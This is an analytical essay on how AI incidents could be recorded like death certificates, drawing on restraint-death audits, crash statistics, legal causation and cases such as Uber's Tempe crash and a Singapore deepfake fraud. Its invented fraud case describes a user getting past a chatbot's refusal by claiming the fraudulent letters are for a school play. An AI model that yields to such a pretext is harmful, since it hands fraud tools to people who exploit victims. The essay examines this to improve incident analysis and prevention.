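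The reviewers judged 48 of the 87 deaths to be homicides, but the medical examiner's office had classified only 12 of those 48 as homicides. It had classified 29 of the others as undetermined, 5 as accidents and 2 as natural. Some of the autopsy reports that reviewers criticised did not list restraint even as a possible factor. In others, the office had accepted that restraint contributed but still had not called the death a homicide.

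A doubtful diagnosis accounts for much of the gap. In 42 cases, the office's cause of death mentioned "excited" or "agitated" delirium, a supposed state of extreme agitation that could kill by itself. Medical organisations have since rejected the diagnosis, including the National Association of Medical Examiners in 2023. The office had classified one of these deaths as a homicide, while the reviewers classified 25 that way. Such a diagnosis makes the cause appear to lie entirely in the person who died, so investigators don't have to ask how long several people lay on top of him. Recording "hallucination" as the cause of an AI incident can likewise make the cause appear to lie entirely in the model, so investigators don't have to ask about the circumstances and decisions that contributed.

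The audit team had picked cases where restraint might have mattered, so these results don't mean that the office was wrong about half of all deaths in custody. The reviewers could also tell from details such as handcuffs when police were involved. Some of the key research on the dangers of holding people face down came out after 2019, which could explain why the office found fewer homicides overall. It less convincingly explains why the office was even less likely to find homicide when police did the restraining.

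### The dispute over medical error

Death certificates have no question about medical errors, and a doctor who mentioned one would often be reporting a colleague. Errors can also be lost in coding, because the rules usually call for replacing an operation with the disease it was meant to treat.

In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University argued in the *BMJ* that medical error was the third leading cause of death in the United States, after heart disease and cancer. They took rates of fatal error from a few earlier studies of hospital records and applied them to all American hospital admissions in 2013, which gave about 251,000 deaths a year. They also proposed adding a field to the death certificate to record whether a preventable complication of medical care had contributed to the death.

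Critics, including the patient safety researchers Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods, objected to almost every step. Most of the earlier studies were designed to measure harm from treatment in general, and some had only about a dozen relevant deaths. An error before a death may not have caused it, as when a cancer patient receives the wrong dose of a drug but would have died that week anyway. The total would also mean that errors caused about a third of all deaths in American hospitals, whereas reviewers who examine hospital deaths individually usually find that only a few per cent were preventable. A 2020 analysis combining such reviews estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, less than a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure.

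The critics' lower estimate is much better supported, but both sides had to use hospital files rather than death certificates. When a form has no field for a cause, later estimates of its effects can differ by a factor of ten. The extra field might help if doctors had to explain what the error was and how it contributed to the death. A bare tick-box would probably produce unreliable data, as the pregnancy checkbox did.

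### Why 94% of crashes were not "due to human error"

Records of machines and their operators have a similar gap, but they name the last person to act instead of the last thing to go wrong in the body. The best-known example is the claim that drivers cause 94% of car crashes.

The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. Its researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2018) explains how they recorded each one. They first identified the event that made the crash imminent, such as a car drifting out of its lane. They then chose a "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event and often "the last failure in the causal chain". They normally chose only one per crash. They assigned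 it to the driver in 94% of cases, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and could not identify it in the remaining 2%.

Suppose a delivery driver falls asleep at the end of a double shift, and the van crosses into oncoming traffic. The critical reason is that the driver was asleep. The employer's schedule cannot be the critical reason, however much it contributed, because it came earlier. On a death certificate, the driver's sleep would be near the top of Part 1 and the schedule on a lower line. A survey that counts only the upper lines will nearly always record a cause involving the driver and omit earlier causes such as the schedule.

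NHTSA warned in almost every section of its fact sheet that the critical reason was not the cause of the crash and did not assign fault. But the agency's website stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the federal board that investigates transport accidents, called the agency's use of the figure "dangerous". Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) reported that the agency removed the statistic within days.

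By then other people were using the figure too, and some still misread it. One Maine resident attached the fact sheet to testimony in favour of ending the state's vehicle inspections, on the grounds that only 2% of accidents were due to the condition of the vehicle. But the researchers at the crash scenes had looked only at the outside of the vehicles, so they would have missed most internal faults.

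The survey did collect information about circumstances. NHTSA's manual for the database lists at least 600 items of data per crash, along with written accounts and photographs. Reducing all this to one figure left the circumstances out. An AI incident database could lose carefully recorded deployment decisions in the same way if its most prominent chart shows only the last failure.

Treating the last failure as the cause of a car crash can also hide the automated system's role, because some driver-assistance systems hand back control less than a second before impact. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, avoids this by analysing crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. A time window is a good way to find cases to investigate but, like the 28-day limit for COVID-19 deaths, it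 does not establish causation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system, or at least its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall from which they did not recover. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. Elish pointed out that the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

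The idea is a useful warning, but Elish developed it from a few cases chosen to illustrate it, and those cases do not show how often people take blame they do not deserve. Investigators still have to find out in each case how much control the operator had, because some operators had plenty and ignored an alarm. A study of public reactions to AI incidents also found that the blame does not always fall on the operator.

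### Who answers for AI incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at what happened after the harm in AIID cases. They analysed all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025 and 4,743 attached reports, most of them from the news media. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed and whether the developer and deployer were known. They then read everything about the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a response, and looked for patterns in similar cases.

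The AIID's editors had hoped that companies would respond by explaining what went wrong. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, only 5 were official statements of the kind the editors wanted. Others could learn little even from these, because the companies promised to learn but did not explain what they would do differently. Most of the other reports covered reactions by victims, parents or lawmakers, or comments that journalists had obtained from a company.

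Some of those comments shifted blame to others. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles by invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could adjust the model themselves. Both comments may have been true, but a reader of the record still needs to know who checked the supplier's work, and who set up the sepsis tool and how.

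Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, mostly ones involving deepfakes, but in 29% of those with responses. Richards and colleagues suggest that victims and lawmakers reacted more strongly because there was nobody to hold to account. That is plausible, but only 48 incidents had responses, and the editors changed what they tagged as a response over time.

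The Tesla cases complicate Elish's idea. When cars on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists tended to blame the company rather than the driver, on the grounds that it had sold an unfinished product. Perhaps a series of similar crashes makes it harder to believe that each driver happened to be careless. If so, that is a good reason for a database to link incidents involving the same system.

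Because this study examined public reactions, it cannot show who caused the harm, but it does show that people who maintain incident databases cannot count on companies to volunteer the details later. Richards and colleagues contrast most of these incidents with the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, for which public investigators published detailed reports. One researcher used those reports and other sources to identify 24 separate risks, including organisational and cultural ones.

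### Four questions about deployment

Hoffmann notes that outsiders can rarely see how an organisation decided to use an AI system. Some definitions also leave the decision out. In Hoffmann's framework, the "chain of harm" runs from the system's deployment to the harm, which excludes the earlier approval. A form therefore needs direct questions about such decisions to capture them. The four questions below would cover most of what was missing from the cases above. The answers are for the invented clinic, with some details added.

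| Question | Answer for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Who approved this use of the system, and for what purpose? | The practice manager, to save night staff some calls |
| What supervision was planned? | A nurse would read the night's conversations each morning |
| What warnings existed before the event, and who had received them? | The developer described the chatbot as a booking tool; a receptionist had reported one odd answer about antibiotics |
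| What had changed before the event? | In March the clinic let the chatbot answer questions about medicines |

The answer to the first question is a role rather than a name, or "nobody". If employees have been using a chatbot without permission, "nobody approved it" is more informative than "human error". The purpose matters because tools approved for one job are often used for another.

The second question is about the plan because the upper lines of the form already cover what people did. Comparing the plan with what people did helps to separate a careless operator from one in a moral crumple zone. If the plan required a driver to take over in under a second, the plan was at fault. At the clinic, the nurse could have done everything right and still have read the advice nine hours after the injection. Puerto Rico also had emergency plans, but they were not designed for anything stronger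 than a Category 1 hurricane, the weakest kind.

The record should state when each warning was given and who received it. A complaint that reached a receptionist but never the manager calls for a different remedy from one that the manager read and ignored. A system's output can also be a warning. The company that tested visa applicants' English could see that its software was flagging almost every recording.

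The question about changes should cover new permissions, model updates, staff cuts and new groups of users. A recent change is often the easiest circumstance to test as a cause, because the editor can compare the event with what happened before. If the chatbot refused medical questions for a year until the clinic changed its settings in March, the editor has little need to guess what the chatbot would have done without the change.

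An editor working from news reports will often have to write "unknown" for all four. The organisation, or a regulator that can demand documents, should be able to fill in at least some of them.

### Does everything become a management failure?

A manager might reasonably object that somebody approved almost every AI system in use, and that almost any system could have had more supervision. If the form always includes these questions about approval and supervision, every incident may be classified as a management failure, and that label would be about as informative as "no circulation" on a death certificate.

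The but-for test does not solve this problem by itself. Without the decision to buy a chatbot, there would have been no chatbot and no bad advice, so every approval passes. The editor has to compare the decision with a specific alternative, as with a system that failed to prevent harm. What could the organisation reasonably have done differently, given what it knew at the time, and would that probably have prevented the harm? If the editor can't name such an alternative, the decision should stay on the record as background and not become a link in the chain. (How far back to trace the chain is a matter for the next section.)

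The clinic's obvious alternative was to leave the chatbot to handle bookings. But suppose it had done so, tested the chatbot's refusals and received no complaints, and the patient had got past a refusal by posing as a nurse. The answers to the same four questions would then largely clear the clinic. Without those answers, a reader might assume that it had been careless.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. After a patient has gone to hospital, an earlier complaint about an odd answer on antibiotics looks like an obvious warning, but it may have been one of thirty minor complaints that month. The form should therefore have a field for the number of other warnings, and editors should be slow to conclude that somebody ought to have noticed this one.

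Managers may also fear that anything they write will count as an admission. In principle, a record can state what caused a harm without assigning guilt. Mary Croker died in 2010 after police officers in Maryland restrained her, and the audit's reviewers concluded that her death was a homicide. The attorney general's office then examined the files and found too little evidence to reopen the criminal case, as it announced in *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review* (2026). Both conclusions could be right because the reviewers and the prosecutors were answering different questions.

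People do not always trust that distinction. By August 2026 the medical examiner's office had not changed any of the 41 certificates under review, including Croker's. Some of the doctors in Puerto Rico had left the hurricane off their certificates partly because they feared liability, and George Washington University recommended legal protection for doctors who record the circumstances of a death in a disaster. A regulator that wants honest answers about AI deployments may have to offer similar protection, such as a rule that nobody can use the answers as an admission of fault. It would also help if someone other than the manager who approved the system filled in the form.

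## Choosing one underlying cause when model, deployment and misuse interact

An editor who has asked about approval, supervision, warnings and recent changes may find several good candidates for the underlying cause. A table that counts each incident once can include only one of them, so the rule for choosing it can determine whether the incident is counted under misuse, deployment or model flaws.

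In this invented case, a developer releases a chatbot in June. It refuses to write fraudulent letters unless the user says they are for a story. In September a homework site opens it to teenagers, although the developer's terms restrict it to adults, and nobody at the site monitors the conversations. In November a sixteen-year-old student asks it for fake letters from a debt collector, to frighten an elderly neighbour into paying money she doesn't owe. The chatbot refuses until he says the letters are for a school play. He posts them two days later, and the neighbour pays £900.

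All three parties made a difference. The neighbour had thrown away an earlier letter that the student wrote himself, and two other chatbots had refused him despite the story about the play, so he needed this chatbot's weak safeguard. He could reach it only through the homework site. Without his dishonesty there would have been no fraud. On a form laid out like a death certificate, the case looks like this:

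| Place on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Line (a) | Neighbour paid £900 |
| Line (b), "due to" | Student posted the fake letters |
| Line (c), "due to" | Chatbot wrote the letters |
| Line (d), "due to" | Safeguard gave way to a story; site opened the chatbot to teenagers without monitoring; student decided to defraud his neighbour |

Line (d) has three entries because none of them caused another. The weak safeguard did not make the site careless, and the site did not make the student dishonest. These are separate histories that met in one conversation, and the form was designed for a single chain. Five possible selection rules give these results:

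| Rule | Selected cause | Heading in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Event nearest the harm | Student posted the letters | Misuse |
| Earliest recorded link | Weak safeguard, going by date | Model flaw |
| Easiest prevention | Site opened the chatbot without monitoring | Deployment choice |
| Departure from a duty or norm | Student's fraud | Misuse |
| No single cause | All three | All three |

### The event nearest the harm

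Read literally, this rule selects the neighbour's payment, which is a poor answer because nearly every fraud ends with the victim paying. A usable version selects the last person who did something wrong, which excludes the victim. Criminal and civil courts once had a similar rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, if several independent attackers fatally wounded someone one after another, only the "last wrongdoer" could be the legal cause of the death.

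Choosing the last wrongful act as the underlying cause is easy, because news reports nearly always describe that act and two editors would seldom disagree about it. But every incident with a dishonest user would then be classified as misuse, whether the safeguard was excellent or missing, so a table of underlying causes could never show which safeguards were weak.

Choosing the last person's action as the underlying cause can delay the remedy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* describes a seven-year period in the late nineteenth century when about 16,000 railway workers died while coupling trains. Managers blamed the deaths on errors by the workers, who were the last people to act. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand, and the death rate fell.

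### The earliest recorded link

ICD coders start from the bottom of the form, with prevention in mind. The earliest link in the fraud case by date is the safeguard the developer released in June. A coder following the ICD steps would instead choose the entry the editor wrote first on line (d), because any of the three entries there could have led to the events on the lines above.

Even June is the earliest date only because the editor began there. The developer may have skipped a test in May to keep up with a competitor, which had its own reasons for hurrying.

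The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule". The chain of events has no natural starting point, so the investigator has to decide when to stop looking. People tend to stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach something familiar that somebody could fix. Rasmussen noted that the "root cause" they settle on is typically an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver.

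Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to searching for a root cause at all. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides on her method, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, list "root cause seduction" as a common trap. Finding a single root cause gives people an illusion of control. They fix that one thing, leave the process that produced it unchanged, and have the same accident again.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a reactor explosion in 2014 at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance. They had turned up the heat when it was already too high, and had not responded to alarms. Leveson writes that most accident reports would label this a human failure and stop there. But nobody had trained these operators to start up the plant, and the control system gave them little or no help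 with it. Everyone also believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst, because scientists had once shown this. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had tested it again. The safety devices worked as designed, but one made things worse by shutting off a gas outlet. The earliest recorded cause could be the operators' actions, their lack of training or the missing test, depending on how far back the investigators looked.

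Leveson sorts causes into three levels: what happened, who or what brought it about, and why the organisation's controls allowed it. Causes at the third level apply to the most accidents, so removing them does the most good. But they are difficult to use in a database because they include factors such as complacency and production pressure, which an editor could find behind almost any incident.

Deciding in advance how far back to trace causes would help. Ezell and colleagues describe a scheme used by aviation investigators that runs from unsafe acts, through their preconditions and supervision, to organisational influences, and goes no further. For an AI database, the stopping point could be the earliest decision by the developer, deployer or user that passes the but-for test against a specific alternative. Asking for a "root cause analysis" does not set a stopping point. *The problem with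 root cause analysis*, on its use in health care, describes it as a range of approaches rather than one technique. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues found that a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI called for such an analysis, but that the EU had not described how to do one.

### The point where prevention would have been easiest

Some legal economists would make the "cheapest cost-avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, pay for it, so that they have a reason to take precautions next time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the cheapest cost-avoider need not be the party that caused the harm.

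In the fraud case, a prevention plan can't depend on the student choosing not to commit fraud, even though that would have been the easiest precaution. Among the organisations, the homework site could probably have acted most easily, by limiting the chatbot to homework or having someone check suspicious conversations. The rule therefore selects the deployment as the underlying cause. This is an attractive answer for a database meant to prevent harm, because it identifies someone who can act promptly.

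Choosing the cause that is easiest to prevent makes the underlying cause depend on facts outside the incident. If a hundred sites use the same chatbot, one repair by the developer may cost less than a hundred monitoring schemes, so the underlying cause becomes the failed safeguard. If a cheap monitoring tool comes out next year, the underlying cause changes back to the lack of monitoring. Editors would also have to estimate costs that companies rarely publish. Ease of prevention belongs in the recommendations that follow an investigation, where people can revise it without altering the statistics.

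### The departure from a duty or norm

People already choose causes partly by asking who broke a rule. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Both people contributed in the same way. Participants rated the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem 5.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other participants rated the same statement about the assistant 2.8 on average.

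Hitchcock and Knobe explain this by arguing that when something abnormal happens, people imagine how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. They argue that this habit is useful because it helps people find suitable things to change. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but she will learn more from thinking about how much she drank the night before.

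This is a good argument for a rule based on norms, though the habit of focusing on what was unusual can mislead. In another experiment they describe, people read about a Mr Jones who died when a truck driver ran a red light, then completed the thought "if only...". Those who read that he had left work early tended to wish he had left at his usual time. Those who read that he had left on time but taken a scenic route wished he had taken his usual one. Warning other drivers about leaving early or taking a scenic route would not be sensible. An editor could similarly focus on the odd detail of the school play.

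In the fraud case, the student committed fraud, the site ignored the developer's terms, and the chatbot did not refuse fraudulent requests as reliably as its developer had promised. If we choose the worst of these three violations as the underlying cause, we will choose misuse here and in every other case where the user is a criminal.

A legal test can at least rule out irrelevant violations. Under the "harm-within-the-risk" test, the harm must be of the kind whose risk made the conduct wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, somebody carelessly drops a can of nitroglycerin, which does not explode but cuts a man's toe, and he bleeds to death. Dropping the can was careless because it might have exploded, so the test is not met. The test also rules out the site's breach of the developer's adults-only rule for its chatbot, if the rule was meant solely to keep disturbing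 content away from children. Leaving the conversations unmonitored is the relevant failing if monitoring is meant to catch users seeking harmful help.

A more serious problem is that norms for AI are still forming. If every chatbot on the market gave in to a story about a play, giving in would be normal, and an editor looking for something abnormal would overlook it. The norm should therefore be a written standard, such as what the developer promised or what a regulator requires, rather than how competing systems behave.

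### Why a deliberate act is said to break the chain

Lawyers have a further reason to stop at the student. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) sets out the two main principles of the classic account, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). The first is that people pick out the abnormal condition as the cause. They don't usually call oxygen the cause of a fire, but they might in a laboratory that takes special care to exclude it. The second is that when somebody freely and deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, the earlier person's conduct no longer counts as the cause of the result. Hart and Honoré held that this was true even when the deliberate act was likely.

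The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later person's act breaks the chain in English and American law. The student meets all of them:

- He acted after the developer and the site had done their part, and his act mattered to the outcome.
- Neither of them gave him the motive.
- He intended the harm, where mere negligence would not have been enough.
- He was in control of his movements and nobody forced him.
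- He was a responsible agent, since sixteen is hardly "very young".

Under this doctrine, he alone is responsible for the fraud. But some courts ask instead whether the earlier party could have foreseen the intervening act. Pretending to want a story is a well-known way to get past a chatbot's refusal, so by that test the earlier party's conduct probably still counts as a cause. The law also doesn't usually hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but one exception is for those who have undertaken to prevent it. A company that advertises a safeguard against fraud may have done something similar.

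Legal scholars disagree about whether any of this describes causation. Jane Stapleton has called judges' appeals to common sense an "empty slogan" that hides policy decisions. Summers replies that psychologists have since tested Hart and Honoré's principles and found them broadly right about how ordinary people think. Even if so, Hart and Honoré conceded that people who understood these habits of thought might not want to be governed by them.

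An incident database has good reason not to treat every deliberate act by a user as breaking the chain of causation. Developers build safeguards against misuse because some users will act deliberately and in bad faith. If a deliberate act always broke the chain, such a safeguard could never be the underlying cause, however badly it worked. That rule suits a court deciding whether to punish the user or make the developer pay, but it would keep the database from showing the developer's engineers when a failed safeguard was the underlying cause.

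### No single cause

The last option is not to choose a single cause. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that philosophers had no right to call any one of them the cause. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, similarly attributed industrial disasters to many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient". The fraud case fits that description. Leveson's method for finding hazards likewise does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes, since designers have to deal with both.

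Listing all three causes is the most accurate of the five answers, and a record should always do so. As a rule for selection, it has two drawbacks. The counts for each cause no longer add up to the number of incidents, as a later section discusses. The list also needs a limit, because every incident has many necessary conditions and somebody still has to decide what to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, which depended on timber in Scotland, oxygen in the air and, if absences count, the failure of Martian spaceships to come to Spain's aid. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that a notion of cause that treated every factor equally would add nothing to a full description of what depended on what.

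### If misuse were treated like a fall or a stabbing

When someone dies from an injury, ICD coders record the circumstance, such as a stabbing, as the underlying cause and record the main injury, such as the wound, beside it. In the fraud case, the student's misuse would correspond to the stabbing and the chatbot's behaviour to the wound, so the misuse would be the underlying cause.

One advantage of this is that the record keeps both the misuse and the safeguard's failure. Hospitals can count skull fractures whether people got them in falls, crashes or assaults. A developer could likewise count how often users got past the safeguard by telling a story, whether they wanted fraudulent letters, abusive messages or something worse. That count would be more useful to its engineers than a total for misuse.

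But the headline table would show only the circumstance. An injury code can't stand alone as the underlying cause of a death, so under the same rule a weak safeguard could never be the underlying cause of an incident. The homework site's decision would not appear at all, because it is neither the attack nor the weak safeguard. The rule also works badly when nobody misused anything. In the clinic case, the editor would have to look for an outside event, and the nearest one is a patient asking about his insulin.

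The comparison is also imperfect because the safeguard was weak for five months before the student found out, whereas a stab wound does not exist before the stabbing. The weakness is more like brittle bones than a fracture, and a doctor would want to treat brittle bones before the next fall.

### What happens if unexpected use does not count

A rule can also decide the matter earlier by excluding some incidents. Under the EU's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider does not have to report harm caused by unexpected use. Suppose the chatbot is a high-risk system and its users do enough damage to count as serious.

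Over a year, 300 people on 40 sites tell the chatbot that a harmful request is for a play, and it complies each time. The developer reviews each case separately, concludes that the user got round a refusal with an unexpected lie, and reports none of them. The regulator therefore records no cases of this weakness.

The draft does include reasonably foreseeable misuse, and after ten or fifty cases the developer could hardly call the lie unexpected. But this safeguard works only if somebody counts the cases across all sites. Each site may know of seven or eight and be unaware of the rest. The developer may hear of only a few, and it has an incentive not to add them up. The regulator never receives the reports that would reveal the pattern. This undercuts the draft's first objective, an early warning system for "potentially harmful patterns".

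American courts once drew a similar line for railways. Under the "first house rule", a railway whose sparks burned down a town was liable only for the houses that the sparks set alight directly, not for those the fire then spread to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the rule to a policy of protecting a young industry from ruin. The rule was made to limit liability, and using it to count the houses that burned because of railway sparks would have left out all those the fire spread to.

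The EU could keep its limit on companies' duties and still get the warning if providers sent a short monthly tally of excluded cases, grouped by the method users found, without fully investigating each one.

### What a written selection rule has to settle

None of the five rules works well alone, so a database will need to combine them and publish the result before editors start using it. One workable version, for a database whose purpose is prevention, would be:

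1. List each decision or fault by the developer, deployer or user that made a difference compared with a specific, reasonable alternative.
2. Record in a separate field whether anyone deliberately misused the system.
3. If the list includes a model flaw or a deployment choice, select that ahead of the misuse.
4. If it includes both, use a combined heading, "model and deployment".
5. If it includes neither, select the misuse.
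6. If the evidence does not allow a choice, select "undetermined".

The fraud case would be classified as "model and deployment", with deliberate misuse marked beside it. If the student had instead asked for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill and used that to cheat his neighbour, the underlying cause would be misuse, because no reasonable safeguard or monitor would have stopped him.

The order of precedence reflects the table's purpose. A police force counting crimes committed with AI would sensibly put misuse first. Putting misuse last could make companies look guilty of their users' crimes, so the database should print the misuse figure next to the main one and repeat that an underlying cause is not a finding of fault.

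The rule should have a separate instruction for omissions that says whose failure to act can count. For example, it could count only failures by people who had promised to act or were required to by a written standard. As with the silent fall alarm, editors also have to ask whether the missing precaution would have worked. A monitor at the homework site would have had two days to read the conversation, but might have believed the story about the play.

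Two omissions can also make it look as if neither mattered. Suppose the developer's software sent no alerts about suspicious conversations, and the site employed nobody to read alerts. Fixing only one of these would have changed nothing, so each organisation can truthfully say its own omission made no difference. Courts usually find nobody liable for the harm in such cases. A database that followed the courts would record no cause. It would be more useful to record that both precautions were missing.

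When causes tie, using a combined heading is more honest than relying on the order of the entries, and it still counts each incident once. If a database's maintainers want a heading that names only one cause, they can publish a fixed ranking, as WHO does for drugs in a poisoning, and accept that the ranking is sometimes arbitrary.

"Undetermined" should mean that someone investigated the incident and could not determine the cause. Incidents that nobody has investigated need a separate label so that the two groups are not mixed. The use of "undetermined" also needs limits, because people can use it to avoid deciding difficult cases, as the audit of restraint deaths in Maryland suggests. But editors should not choose misuse as the underlying cause merely because the user's part is the easiest to prove.

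The evidence often narrows the choice without settling it. WHO's guide has separate instructions for certificates where a doctor has written "either" one condition "or" another, and for deaths where the intent is undetermined. Suppose the homework site had deleted its logs, and nobody could tell whether the student's story got past the safeguard or the site had switched the safeguard off. If the cause were recorded as "undetermined: safeguard or site settings", both companies would still know what to check.

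## Three AI incidents recorded in certificate form

Records of real incidents have gaps, unlike the invented clinic and homework site examples, where every detail could be filled in. The three records below follow the layout of the death certificate, with two added rows. One gives the strength of the evidence that the AI system was a cause, on the scale adapted earlier from drug monitoring. The other lists what remains undetermined.

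### A test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors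 Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The board also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and some months before the crash had cut the crew from two people to one.

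| Entry | Tempe |
|---|---|
| Terminal event | Test car hit Herzberg |
| Intermediate links | Operator was looking at her phone and did not brake; software did not recognise a pedestrian and delayed braking |
| Starting point | Uber tested on public roads with one operator, few checks on her attention and the car's own emergency braking off |
| Contributing conditions | Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, impaired; Arizona did little to oversee the tests |
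| Strength of evidence | Probable at least: vehicle data and in-car video show the sequence |
| Undetermined | Whether a second operator would have reacted in time |

The form separates two kinds of factors that the NTSB calls "contributing". Uber's weak oversight helps to explain why the operator could watch her phone night after night, so it belongs on a line below her distraction. Nothing Uber did caused Herzberg to cross the road, so her crossing belongs in Part 2. The board's list of probable cause and contributing factors also leaves out the software's mistakes, so an incident record copied only from that list would not show that the AI had failed.

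A record based on the first week's news would have been less accurate. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that it would have been hard for a human driver or the software to avoid, which made the victim's crossing look like the only cause. In June the police reported that the operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and attention shifted to her. The public learned of the one-second delay only when the NTSB released its documents, twenty months after the crash.

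Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Informed people still disagree about which of these entries should come first. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that is a good argument for putting her inattention first. But its then chairman called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Vasquez's lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone. If they were right, the employer's messages also belong in the chain. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone,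 because she took nearly all the legal blame but could have been watching the road.

### A video call in Singapore, 2025

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message on 24 March 2025 from someone posing as its chief financial officer. The sender told him to join a video conference about restructuring the business and to contact a lawyer. The supposed lawyer called him, stressed confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 25 March he joined a Zoom call in which the fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and others. The next day he transferred over US$499,000 to a local company account that the fraudsters controlled.

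He became suspicious on 27 March, when they asked for another US$1.4 million, and alerted the bank. By then most of the money was in Hong Kong. Police there froze it on 28 March, and police in Singapore seized the rest.

| Entry | Singapore |
|---|---|
| Terminal event | Finance director transferred over US$499,000 |
| Intermediate links | Deepfaked executives and a false lawyer convinced him; the payment went through without a check that exposed the fraud |
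| Starting point | Fraudsters decided to impersonate the company's executives |
| Contributing conditions | A suitable deepfake tool was available; the non-disclosure agreement discouraged him from asking colleagues |
| Strength of evidence | Certain that it was fraud; between possible and probable that it needed the deepfakes |
| Undetermined | Which tool the fraudsters used and whether it had safeguards; how the company approved payments |

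The tool worked as intended, producing faces good enough to pass for real people. It is harder to say whether the fraud would have succeeded without it. The finance director had signed the non-disclosure agreement before he saw anyone's face, and fraudsters were talking companies into large transfers long before deepfakes existed. But he paid only after the call, and a group of familiar executives is more persuasive than a message. The most useful missing evidence would be his account of what convinced him.

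The record contains almost no information about the company's payment controls. The police advise businesses to set up ways of verifying video calls, and to check urgent payment instructions with the people concerned through established channels, but this general advice does not establish that the company lacked such rules. The company may have had a call-back rule that the finance director skipped because he had promised secrecy, or it may have let one person move half a million dollars alone. The first problem would call for training and the second for requiring another signature, so an editor should write "unknown" instead of "weak controls".

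The tool's availability has the same problem. To list it as a fault, an editor would need to name a specific alternative, such as a tool that refuses to copy a real person's face without permission. Nobody has said which tool was used. It could have been an ordinary commercial product or one built for crime, and Hoffmann often could not tell which kind was used either.

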